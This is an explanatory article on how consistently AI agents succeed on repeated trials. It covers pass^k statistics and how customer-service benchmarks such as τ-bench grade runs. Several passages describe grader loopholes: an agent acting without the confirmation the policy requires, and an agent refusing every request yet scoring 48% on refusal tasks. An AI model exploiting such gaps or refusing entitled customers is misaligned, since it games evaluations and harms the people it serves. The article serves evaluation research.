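# How consistently tool-using reasoning agents succeed when the same task is repeated

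## Agents, tools and repeated trials

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task ends. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce new text, one small piece at a time. Tools let an agent act outside the conversation, for example by looking up a booking, editing a file or issuing a refund. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, lists research, software engineering and customer service among the jobs for which developers have built agents. It also notes that AI systems can produce inconsistent outputs from identical inputs. An agent may therefore complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

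Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, illustrate the problem with an invented airline whose agent handles refund requests. A customer makes the same request five times, under the same conditions and refund rules, and the agent approves it three times and denies it twice. Its success rate is 60% if the rules require a refund and 40% if they don't.

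Five real customers in the same position would notice that three of them got refunds and two did not, and the airline would face reputational damage and possibly legal liability. Rabanser and colleagues recount a 2024 case in which a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a man because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. That case involved a single wrong answer rather than conflicting ones, but an agent that decides like cases differently will also give some customers a wrong answer.

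### How an agent carries out a task

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines a tool as an external system or platform that an agent interacts with to perform its tasks. The agent uses a tool by writing a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the details the tool needs, such as a reservation number. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, includes an airline agent with 13 tools. Six of them can change the database, for example by booking or cancelling a flight or sending a compensation certificate. A tool call that makes a change like this is a write action. An agent's environment consists of the databases, files, websites and machines it acts on through its tools.

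The agent also receives a policy, the written rules it must follow. Under the τ-bench airline's policy, a customer may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or at any time if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class customers may still cancel, but economy customers may do so only if they bought travel insurance and their reason qualifies. The cancellation tool does not check these rules and will cancel a reservation even when the policy forbids it, so the right decision depends on the model reading the rules and applying them to the facts.

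A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the program around it that supplies the prompt and tools and calls the model in a loop. At each turn, the scaffold gives the model the policy, the list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model writes either a message to the customer or a tool call. The scaffold delivers the message or executes the call, adds the customer's reply or the tool's result to the record, and begins the next turn.

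Yao and colleagues print one such conversation in full. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a second language model played the customer, Mia Li, who wanted to fly from New York to Seattle on May 20. The agent asked for her user ID and trip details, then called a tool to fetch her profile, which listed a gold membership, two credit cards and two travel certificates worth $100 and $250. A search for direct flights returned two, leaving at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. She did not want to leave before 11 a.m., so the agent searched for flights with one stop and offered her the two evening connections among the four results. She chose the one that cost $255 in total and asked to pay with both certificates. The agent told her that the policy allows only one per reservation and proposed using the $250 certificate and charging the remaining $5 to a credit card. After she agreed, it booked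 the flight, which was its only write action.

The booking also included three checked bags, although the agent never asked how many the customer was bringing. It put three in its summary, which is the free allowance for a gold member in economy, and she confirmed the summary. The simulated customer's hidden instructions specified three bags, so the booking was correct. If the agent had written zero on another attempt and the customer had not objected, the booking would have been wrong. Even a short, successful conversation contains several points where slightly different wording would have changed the outcome.

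A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the reasoning, messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Two trajectories can differ in wording or search order and still end in the same correct booking. These differences matter to someone auditing the agent's work but do not affect the customer.

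A trial is one complete attempt at a task. The agent starts each trial with no memory of earlier attempts, and the database returns to its original state. In τ-bench, the customer's instructions and the behaviour of the database also stay the same from trial to trial. The two language models can still produce different text each time, because a model usually picks each piece of text at random from among the likely continuations.

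Repeated trials measure the model and its scaffold together. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's learned parameters and Σ is the scaffold, including its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. By this definition, the same model in a different scaffold is a different agent, and it may be more or less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues list their use of a single scaffold for each of their two benchmarks as a limitation of their measurements.

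### Reasoning models and how training produces them

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out extended reasoning before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then interpreted the clues to fit. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. An agent built on such a model can reason in the same way between steps. Before it cancels a reservation, it can write down the fare class, booking time and insurance, and compare them with the policy. The extra text takes more computing power and does not always help, because the reasoning can be irrelevant or repetitive.

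Much of this ability comes from outcome-rewarded training, a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward for an attempt depends only on whether its final result is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the procedure in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model without reasoning training and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A program rewarded attempts whose final answer matched the known one or whose code passed the test cases. The only other reward was for following the required layout, with the reasoning before the answer. The training algorithm then made attempts that scored above their group's average more likely, and those below it less likely. Nobody told the model how to reason, but over 10,400 training steps it came to write longer reasoning, check its own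 work and try alternatives. Its average success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

That figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over problems, and the problems involve no customer, no tools and no policy.

### Two uses of repetition

How much inconsistency matters depends on whether people can choose among repeated attempts. A programmer with automated tests that any correct bug fix must pass can run an agent ten times, test the results and keep the best. The failed attempts use up some money and computing time. A support agent that serves ten customers also makes ten attempts, but each customer gets only one, and a customer who is wrongly refused gains nothing from the other nine. Yao and colleagues write that real-world agents "only have one chance to serve the user".

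Suppose that an agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts, like the refund agent when the refund is due, and that the attempts are independent. The programmer's chance of getting at least one success in ten attempts is above 99.9%, but the chance that all ten customers get the right decision is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, four of the ten customers will get the wrong decision.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a benchmark of business tasks, describes success in at least one attempt as the discovery of a successful trajectory and success in every attempt as dependable repeated execution. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent that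 does much better with several attempts than with one can produce solutions that it does not produce consistently. The same paper warns against treating pass@k as the single-attempt success rate that further training would reach, because pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current agent and neither predicts nor limits what training can achieve.

The programmer's advantage depends on having tests that can tell a correct program from a faulty one, since otherwise there is no good way to choose among the attempts. It also depends on being able to discard failures, which is easier with a draft program than with a refund that has already been sent. Some programming lacks these conditions too. An agent that changes a company's software overnight, with nobody comparing alternative versions afterwards, is in much the same position as the airline's support agent. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark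 for coding agents, treats at least one success in three trials as a sign of capability and three successes in three as a sign of reliability, and argues that consistency matters more as coding agents come to work autonomously.

Variation is also welcome for some tasks. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would not help much if it returned the same ideas every time. For the airline, consistency alone is not enough, because every-attempt success requires the agent to be right each time. An agent that denied all five refund requests would be perfectly consistent, but if the refund was due, it would be wrong every time.

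### Average success and success on every attempt

Benchmarks usually report average success, which doesn't show how often an agent succeeds on every attempt at a task. One agent might always complete the same 60% of its tasks and always fail the rest, while another completes every task 60% of the time. Both average 60%. Over ten attempts at each task, the first agent succeeds every time on 60% of the tasks, and the second on fewer than 1%. Rabanser and colleagues consider fixed failures far more manageable, since developers can identify the tasks that fail and put safeguards around them.

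Reliability still needs separate study as agents become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues grant that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Short of that limit, how much an improvement helps reliability depends heavily on the starting success rate. A 50-point gain on a task, from zero to 50%, raises the chance of ten successes in a row only from zero to about 0.1%. A 10-point gain from 90% to 100% raises that chance from about 35% to 100%.

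Average success can therefore rise a lot while the share of tasks an agent completes on every attempt rises a lot or hardly at all. Reasoning training greatly raised average success, but that increase alone doesn't show how much it raised success on every attempt.

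## How every-attempt success is calculated

Suppose that an agent has a fixed chance p of completing a particular task on any one trial, and that no trial affects another. The chance that k trials all succeed is pᵏ. The chance that all k fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging these over the tasks in a benchmark gives the two measures:

pass^k = the average over tasks of pᵏ

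pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When k is 1, both equal the average of p, the usual headline score. Testers can't observe p directly, so they run each task n times, count the successes, c, and estimate pᵏ from n and c.

### Estimating from a limited number of trials

One way to estimate pass@k is to run every task exactly k times and count the tasks with at least one success. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) warned that this can give very noisy results. To test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, they generated 200 programs per problem, more than the largest k they wanted to report, and in effect averaged over every possible set of k programs from the 200. Yao and colleagues apply the same method to pass^k.

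Take a task with eight trials, of which six succeeded, and let k be 4. There are 70 ways to choose four trials out of eight, a number that mathematicians write as C(8, 4). A set of four successes has to come from the six successful trials, and there are C(6, 4) = 15 of those. The estimate of pass^4 for this task is therefore 15/70, or 0.214. In general:

estimate of pass^k for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

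Drawing the trials one at a time gives the same answer: 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 = 0.214. If there are fewer than k successes, the estimate is zero.

For pass@k, the tester counts the sets that contain only failures and subtracts their share from 1:

estimate of pass@k for one task = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

In the example there are only two failures, so every set of four includes a success and the estimate of pass@4 is 1.

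Both estimates are unbiased, which means that their average over many repeats of the eight-trial experiment would approach the true value. Any set of four trials chosen without looking at the results has a probability of p⁴ of containing only successes. The formula averages over 70 such sets, so its expected value is also p⁴. Many of the sets share trials, which affects how much the estimate varies but not its expected value. The same argument works for pass@k, using the probability (1 − p)⁴ that all four trials fail.

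### Why the common shortcut is too high

*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025), a short explainer for developers, gives a simpler formula for pass^k, (c/n)ᵏ. For six successes in eight trials and k = 4, this gives 0.75⁴, or 0.316, which is about 48% higher than 0.214.

The larger figure is exactly right for a task whose true success rate is 0.75, but it is not necessarily the better estimate, because an agent with that rate will not get six successes in every set of eight trials. The table shows how often each count would occur and what the two formulas give for pass^4.

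| Successes in 8 trials | How often this occurs if p = 0.75 | Unbiased estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 26.7% | 0.500 | 0.586 |
| 6 | 31.1% | 0.214 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 20.8% | 0.071 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 8.7% | 0.014 | 0.063 |
| 3 or fewer | 2.7% | 0 | 0.020 or less |
| Average, weighted by frequency | | 0.316 | 0.393 |

The unbiased estimates average 0.316, the true value, while the shortcut averages 0.393. A lucky count raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it, so the errors don't cancel. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* explains the same bias by showing that the shortcut is equivalent to drawing k trials from the n and putting each one back before the next draw. One successful trial can then count several times towards a run of four, whereas a new trial could fail.

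The bias shrinks as n grows, so the score depends on the number of trials. For the same task, the shortcut averages 0.463 with four trials, 0.393 with eight and 0.348 with 20, so the agent would seem to get worse with more testing. Chen and colleagues found the reverse for pass@k, where the matching shortcut gives scores that are too low and can rise with more samples. That error did not fully disappear even when n was more than five times k. With enough trials, the shortcut makes little difference. In Schmid's own example of 70 successes in 100 trials, it gives 0.343 for pass^3, while the unbiased formula gives 0.339. However, few agent benchmarks run close to 100 trials per task. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which uses 20 trials per task, gives an error formula for the shortcut version of pass^k.

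### How success varies across tasks

Pass^k averages pᵏ over all tasks, so it depends on how an agent's successes are spread across them. The two agents described earlier both average 60%, but pass^8 is 0.60 for the one that always solves the same tasks and 0.6⁸, or about 0.017, for the one that solves every task 60% of the time. Any real agent with that average falls between these two extremes.

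The result that made pass^k well known came from Yao and colleagues in 2024. They reported that GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single trial, while its pass^8 was just under 25%. The agent must have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others, although the drop is often taken as a sign of how erratic it was. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, which is less than a tenth of the actual figure. The benchmark's designers saw a similar pattern in an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. They ran it at least 40 times on each retail task and found success rates across the whole range.

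Two agents can have the same pass^1 and pass^8 but differ in how reliably they solve individual tasks. An agent that always solves a quarter of its tasks and solves the rest 48% of the time has a pass^1 of 61% and a pass^8 of 25%. A second agent that solves 58% of its tasks 90% of the time and the rest 21% of the time has the same scores, but it has no task that it always solves. Over longer runs the agents' scores diverge, with a pass^50 of 25% for the first and about 0.3% for the second. A company deciding which requests to hand over to an agent needs the success rate for each kind of request as well as the average.

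A similar confusion arises when someone raises the headline score to the power k. For GPT-4o, this gives the 2% above (0.61⁸), which is the chance that the agent correctly serves eight customers whose requests are each picked at random from the benchmark, however its success varies across tasks. Pass^8 instead measures the chance that it correctly serves eight customers who all bring the same request. Schmid's example mixes these two cases, since it starts from a 70% success rate on individual requests and calculates the chance of handling three requests in a row.

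### The gap between pass@k and pass^k

Rabanser and colleagues treat the distance between pass@k and pass^k as a direct sign that agents can do tasks that they do not do reliably. For a single task, the distance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − pᵏ

which is the chance that k trials include both a success and a failure. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, and for any k above 1 it is largest when p is 0.5.

An improving agent can therefore show a widening gap. If an agent succeeds on 10% of its trials at every task, its pass@4 is 0.344 and its pass^4 is 0.0001, so the gap is about 0.34. If training raises its success rate to 50%, pass@4 rises to 0.938 and pass^4 to 0.063, and the gap grows to 0.875. At a 90% success rate, the gap is back to 0.34. An agent that nearly always fails can thus have the same gap as one that nearly always succeeds. The gap is even less informative at k = 8, where it is above 0.83 for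 every success rate between 20% and 80%.

Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. More varied attempts are more likely to include one that works, so a developer who tunes an agent for pass@k may be making it less consistent.

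The gap is easiest to interpret when k equals the number of trials, because it is then the share of tasks with mixed results. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time, so it solved about 42% only some of the time. It never solved the remaining 22% or so. These three shares are more informative than the gap alone because they also show how many tasks the agent never solved.

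### Measures of consistency alone

Since pass^k combines ability with consistency, several groups have tried to measure consistency separately. Each of their measures gives a misleadingly good or bad score in some cases.

**The ratio pass^k / pass^1.** *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026), a version of τ-bench's successor in Southeast Asian languages, defines robustness as pass^3 divided by pass^1. If an agent has just succeeded at a randomly chosen task, the ratio is the chance that the next k − 1 trials of that task also succeed. Tasks that the agent never solves drop out of the calculation, so an agent that always solves 5% of its tasks and never solves the others gets a perfect score of 1. Nguyen and colleagues rightly note that a high ratio does not mean high quality. In the fully translated version of the benchmark, Qwen3-235B had the lowest pass^1 but the highest ratio,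 0.63, while Kimi-K2.5 had the highest pass^1 but the lowest ratio, 0.59.

The ratio also depends partly on the agent's ability. If an agent has the same success rate p on every task, the ratio is pᵏ⁻¹, so with k = 3 it rises from 0.36 to 0.81 as p goes from 60% to 90%.

Rabanser and colleagues measure **outcome consistency** as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, estimating p from the success rate over five trials. The score is 1 if the trials of a task all end the same way and 0 if they split evenly. The formula comes from the chance that two trials agree, p² + (1 − p)². Doubling that chance and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)². The refund agent with a 60% success rate scores 0.04.

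Consistent failure scores as high as consistent success on this measure, so an agent that wrongly denied every refund would score 1. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its score falls from 0.64 to 0. The measure is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that averages 50% across tasks can score anything from 0 to 1, while one that averages 95% can't score below 0.81, because it fails too rarely to be very inconsistent.

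Five trials also make agents look more consistent than they are. A task that an agent solves exactly half the time should score 0, but five trials can't split evenly, and the estimate averages 0.2. The estimate is biased because the formula squares a noisy success rate, and the shortcut for pass^k is biased for the same reason.

Princeton HAL's *Methodology*, a web page on the same set of measures, still gives a different formula. It divides the sample variance of the outcomes by p(1 − p), subtracts the result from 1 and sets negative values to zero. When five success-or-failure trials give mixed results, the sample variance is always 1.25 times the observed p(1 − p), so the task scores zero whether the trials split four to one or three to two. The published paper credits four readers with spotting a mistake in an earlier version of its formula, which may well be the version on the web page.

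**Intraclass correlation.** Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, borrow a measure that medical researchers use to check whether repeated tests of the same patient agree. It is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

For success-or-failure outcomes, the variance between tasks is the variance of p, each task's success rate, and the total variance is m(1 − m), where m is pass^1. The ICC is 1 if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, and 0 if all tasks have the same success rate, other than 0 or 1. Pass^2 equals m² + ICC × m(1 − m).

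Mustahsan and colleagues compare two evaluations in which an agent is 73% accurate, the first with an ICC of 0.66 and the second with an ICC of 0.30. By this formula, two trials of the same task both succeed 66% of the time in the first evaluation and 59% in the second. The difference is much clearer in how often one trial succeeds and the other fails, which is 13% of the time in the first and 28% in the second. The ICC is therefore useful for comparing agents with the same accuracy on the same tasks.

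The ICC is much less useful across different sets of tasks, because adding some trivial tasks and some impossible ones raises it without any change in the agent. Mustahsan and colleagues call a value below 0.50 poor reliability, but acknowledge that it can also mean the tasks are too similar in difficulty. An agent that solves every task 95% of the time has an ICC of zero. The table compares this case with the others.

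| Agent | pass^1 | pass^8 | pass^8 / pass^1 | Outcome consistency | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 60% of tasks, never the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solves every task 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.017 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Solves every task 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Always solves 5% of tasks, never the rest | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
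| Never solves any task | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1.00 | undefined |

All three consistency measures rank the agent that solves 5% of its tasks above the one that solves each task 95% of the time. Only pass^1 and pass^8 rank them as a customer would. A consistency measure can help explain why an agent's pass^k is low, but it means little without pass^1.

### When trials are not independent

The formula pᵏ assumes that trials are independent and that p stays the same. This is reasonable in τ-bench because only the text from the two language models varies between trials. It is less safe when agents use live websites or busy servers. Mustahsan and colleagues list rate limits, slow responses and timeouts among the things that vary between trials, and these often affect many trials at once.

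Suppose an agent relies on a booking service that works on half of all days. The agent's success rate is 90% on good days and 30% on bad ones, or 60% overall. If four customers come on different, randomly chosen days, the chance that all four get the right result is 13%. A tester who runs every trial in one afternoon will estimate pass^4 at around 66% on a good day and 1% on a bad day. Both estimates are far from 13%, and running more trials that afternoon won't correct them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* leaves dependent trials to future work, so its error formulas do not cover this case.

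### Error bars

Even with independent trials, an estimate for a single task is very rough. For the task in the first table, with a true pass^4 of 0.316, the unbiased estimate from eight trials has a standard error of 0.29. Averaging over 115 tasks like that one, the number in τ-bench's retail set, would reduce the standard error to about 0.027, for a 95% margin of roughly five percentage points either way.

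That margin covers only the randomness of the trials. It is the right one for a claim about these 115 tasks, and more trials can make it as small as anyone likes. A claim about retail requests in general also has to allow for the choice of tasks, since another 115 might have been easier or harder. The variance of the average is then

(variance of pᵏ between tasks + average variance of the estimate within a task) / number of tasks

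Extra trials reduce only the second term. The agent that always solves 60% of its tasks and never solves the rest gets the same results in every trial, but with 115 tasks its pass^8 still has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points as an estimate for the wider population of tasks.

A common mistake is to treat every trial as a separate task. The *Hierarchical Statistical Framework* paper simulates 20 tasks with 20 trials each and gets an average success rate of 0.48. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, but the correct figure is 0.073, almost three times as large. Mustahsan and colleagues include the mistaken formula in their recommendations, although they give the correct breakdown later. *One Success Isn't Reliability* avoids the mistake in its error bars for pass^1 by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 results together. The same procedure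 works for pass^k.

Standard errors can also be misleadingly small. If an agent succeeds in all eight trials, putting the observed rate into the variance formula, as is usual, gives a standard error of zero. Yet an agent with a true success rate of 69% has a true pass^8 of only 5%, so it will succeed in all eight trials about one time in 20. Bayesian methods avoid this false certainty by starting from a range of plausible success rates and narrowing it as results come in. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues) proposes one because pass@k rankings are often unstable when there are few trials. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) uses results from all the tasks to improve the estimate for the benchmark. Both methods were designed with pass@k in mind, but pass^k is the same calculation with successes and failures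 swapped, so the approach should carry over.

Two versions of an agent tested on the same tasks are better compared task by task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count the tasks that become solved on every trial and those that stop being so, then use McNemar's test to check whether the difference between the two counts is larger than chance would produce. Thirty gains and 10 losses would be convincing evidence of an improvement, but 12 gains and 10 losses would not. They also use Wilcoxon's test to detect smaller changes, such as a task going from one success in three trials to two.

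### Why k and n both matter

A pass^k score means little unless k is stated. An agent that solves every task 60% of the time has a pass^3 of 22% and a pass^8 of under 2%, so one agent's pass^3 can't be usefully compared with another's pass^8. Calculating pass^8 from five trials also requires an assumption about how success rates vary across tasks. The two imaginary agents with identical scores at k = 8 and very different ones at k = 50 show how wrong such an assumption can be.

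The number of trials, n, affects how precise the score is and, with the shortcut, how inflated it is. Benchmark reports have not always used the same n for every model. *PythonSaga* (2024), a programming benchmark, reports that the developers of the StarCoder model used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a paid interface. With the unbiased formula, this difference makes some scores noisier than others but does not favour either group.

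Running exactly k trials per task is valid but wastes information, because each task then scores either 1 or 0. For the task with a 75% success rate, increasing the trials from four to eight cuts the standard error of pass^4 from 0.47 to 0.29. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of text-generating models, recommends running 2k to 4k trials per task to estimate pass@k, based on the worst case over all possible success rates. The worst case is the same for pass^k, so by that rule pass^8 needs 16 to 32 trials per task.

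Running many trials per task can conflict with the best way to measure average success. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with 400 trials in total and tasks that vary a lot in difficulty, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. But four trials per task are too few to estimate pass^8 at all. With a fixed number of trials, a benchmark designer has to choose between covering more tasks and measuring success over more repeated attempts at each one.

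## How customer-service benchmarks run and grade a conversation

Every formula for pass^k uses the number of successful trials, so the result depends on how a benchmark defines success. τ-bench grades what the agent did to a database and ignores most of what it wrote, because a conversation, unlike a mathematics problem, has no single final answer that a program can compare with a known one.

### The parts of a τ-bench task

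τ-bench covers two businesses, an online shop and an airline, each with its own database, tools and policy. By the count in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which presents the benchmark's successor, the shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has seven tools that write to it and six that only read. The database is hidden from both sides of the conversation. The agent learns about an order only by calling a tool, and the customer knows only what the agent writes.

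A language model plays the customer as a simulated user, following instructions that describe who the customer is, what they want and how they will choose if the agent offers alternatives. The agent never sees these instructions and has to ask questions to learn the request. The simulated user ends the conversation by writing a stop marker.

For each task, the benchmark's designers wrote an answer key, which lists the write actions that a correct agent would take and any facts that it must tell the customer. The grade combines two checks:

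reward = (final database is correct) × (required information was given)

Each check scores 1 or 0, so the reward is 1 only if both succeed. There is no partial credit.

### One retail task from request to grade

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a customer called Mei Davis, who has received an order that includes a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair. She wants to return the bottle and exchange the other two items for the cheapest versions. Her instructions are to mention both requests together. If she can have only one, she will take whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

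She can have only the return or the exchange, because the shop's policy does not allow both on the same order. In a successful trial, the agent might ask for her name and postcode, find her account and fetch the order. It then looks up the other versions of the pet bed and the chair and works out that the exchange would save her $41.64, while returning the bottle would save $54.04. It gives her both figures and explains that she must choose. She picks the return, the agent lists the details and asks her to confirm, and she agrees. The agent then makes the only write action in the answer key, a call to the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.

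To grade the trial, a program takes a fresh copy of the database, carries out the write action from the key and compares the result with the database the agent left. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". An agent scores zero if it also returns the pet bed, or if it makes the right return but never mentions the smaller saving. Fetching the order three times before acting does not lower the score, because reading does not change the database.

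Mistakes in write actions therefore greatly reduce the chance of success. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared runs by three models with successful reference runs of the same tasks. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing write action cut the odds of success by 87% to 96%, depending on the model, while each extra or missing read action cut them by 4% to 19%. Some of this contrast follows from the grading rule, since an extra refund changes the final database and an extra search cannot.

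### What changes between trials

When the benchmark repeats the task, only the wording of the conversation changes. In one trial Mei Davis may give her postcode straight away, and in another the agent may have to ask for it.

The simulated user's instructions are meant to lead to one correct outcome however the conversation goes. "Whatever saves you more" settles her choice in advance, so a trial that ends with an exchange is a failure and can't be explained by a different preference. Without this rule, she could choose differently each time, and a fixed answer key would mark some correct trials as wrong.

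### What the grade leaves out

Suppose the agent works out that the return saves more and issues it without asking. The policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any write action, but the final database still matches the key, so the trial passes if the agent has mentioned both figures. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this case and describe a reward of 1 as necessary for success but not always sufficient. An agent with this habit could pass all eight trials because the simulated customer would have agreed anyway, though some real customers would not.

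The check on information is loose too. An agent that attached the two savings to the wrong options would still pass it, because both numbers would appear in what it wrote. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read whole trajectories to find breaches that the grade doesn't reflect, such as failing to verify the customer's identity or making an unauthorised change.

Grading has a more basic gap on tasks where the agent should refuse. *Veritas* (2026), a study of programs that grade agents, found that the reference solution changes nothing in the database on 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ², so the grader cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. An agent that refused every request would pass those 24 tasks on every trial and score a pass^k of 48% for any k, without ever helping a customer who was entitled to help.

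### τ²: tools in the customer's hands

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk to the agent. A real customer whose mobile data has stopped working may also need to change something on their phone, such as switching off airplane mode. Barres, Dong and colleagues added a telecom domain to τ² in which the simulated customer has 30 tools for a mock phone, half for changing its settings and half for reading them. The agent can enable roaming on the customer's account but can't operate the phone, so it has to get the customer to check the status bar, report what it shows and change the right setting.

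This also makes the simulated user easier to control. If the agent asks about signal strength, the user calls a tool and reports the result. A user with only written instructions might have to make up an answer. In the benchmark's own tests, critical errors by the simulated user were half as common in telecom (6%) as in retail (12%).

A program builds the telecom tasks out of small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, the steps that repair it and a test that the repair has worked. Combining faults from 15 groups gives 2,285 tasks, from which the designers drew a balanced set of 114. The program confirms that the listed steps solve each task and that the problem remains until the last step. The grade depends only on tests of the final state, such as whether the phone has service. Building tasks this way largely prevents errors in which the answer key doesn't solve the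 customer's problem.

Grading of the older τ² domains varies between implementations. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes the official scorer as requiring an exact match with the target database. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a UK government reimplementation, also gives airline tasks some goals in ordinary language and uses a language model to judge whether the agent met them. That model can judge identical conversations differently, which adds inconsistency that the agent didn't cause.

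### τ³: voice and a library of documents

Sierra, the company that develops τ-bench, released τ³ in March 2026 with two additions and corrections to older tasks. The first addition, τ-Voice, turns the conversation into a phone call. According to Sierra, it reuses 278 existing tasks with the same tools, policies and grader, so a voice agent's score can be compared directly with a text agent's. The caller may have an accent, a noisy background or a poor connection, and can interrupt. An agent that mishears one letter of a confirmation code can't verify the caller and fails the rest of the task.

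The other addition, τ-Banking, is set in a fictional bank and comes from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). In the older domains, the agent receives the whole policy and a full list of tools at the start. In τ-Banking, the rules are spread over 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and the agent has to search for the ones it needs. The 97 tasks depend on an average of 18.6 documents each and take between one and 33 tool calls.

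The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and the agent can use one only after finding its name and the inputs it requires. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the agent must cancel it instead because of the card's rules and the customer's transaction history. An agent that doesn't find the relevant document may not know that the right tool exists.

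τ-Banking also scripts the simulated user more tightly. A task can specify that once the agent has frozen all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer reports finding one in a jacket pocket. The language model improvises whatever the script does not cover. Most grades still come from comparing databases, and this has its own pitfalls. Inspect Evals found that the original code has no table for one type of report, so an agent can file the report without anything being saved. Inspect Evals considers the scores unaffected, because the expected database lacks the report too. By the same logic, however, an agent that never filed it would also match, unless the task separately checked for the call.

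Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked every answer and worked through at least one correct solution by hand. After the main experiments, reviewers went through the trajectories again to look for unintended shortcuts.

### CAR-bench: requests that an agent cannot or should not carry out yet

Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, argue that earlier tests pay too little attention to two common situations, in which the agent lacks the means to do what the user wants or the request is unclear. Their benchmark simulates an in-car assistant with 58 tools for navigation, charging, climate, email and so on, and 19 policies. It has 100 ordinary tasks and two further types:

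- In 90 "hallucination" tasks, the designers take an ordinary task and remove something it needs, such as the tool that finds routes, one of the tool's settings or part of its results. The agent succeeds only if it admits that it can't do what the driver asked.
- In 50 "disambiguation" tasks, the request has more than one reading. A driver asks to go to Paris, and there are several routes. If the stored preferences show that this driver always wants the fastest, the agent should use them, and it fails if it asks an unnecessary question. If nothing on file settles the matter, it has to ask before it acts.

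The public set has since grown to 254 tasks, according to *Policy as Code* (2026), which describes an agent built for the benchmark.

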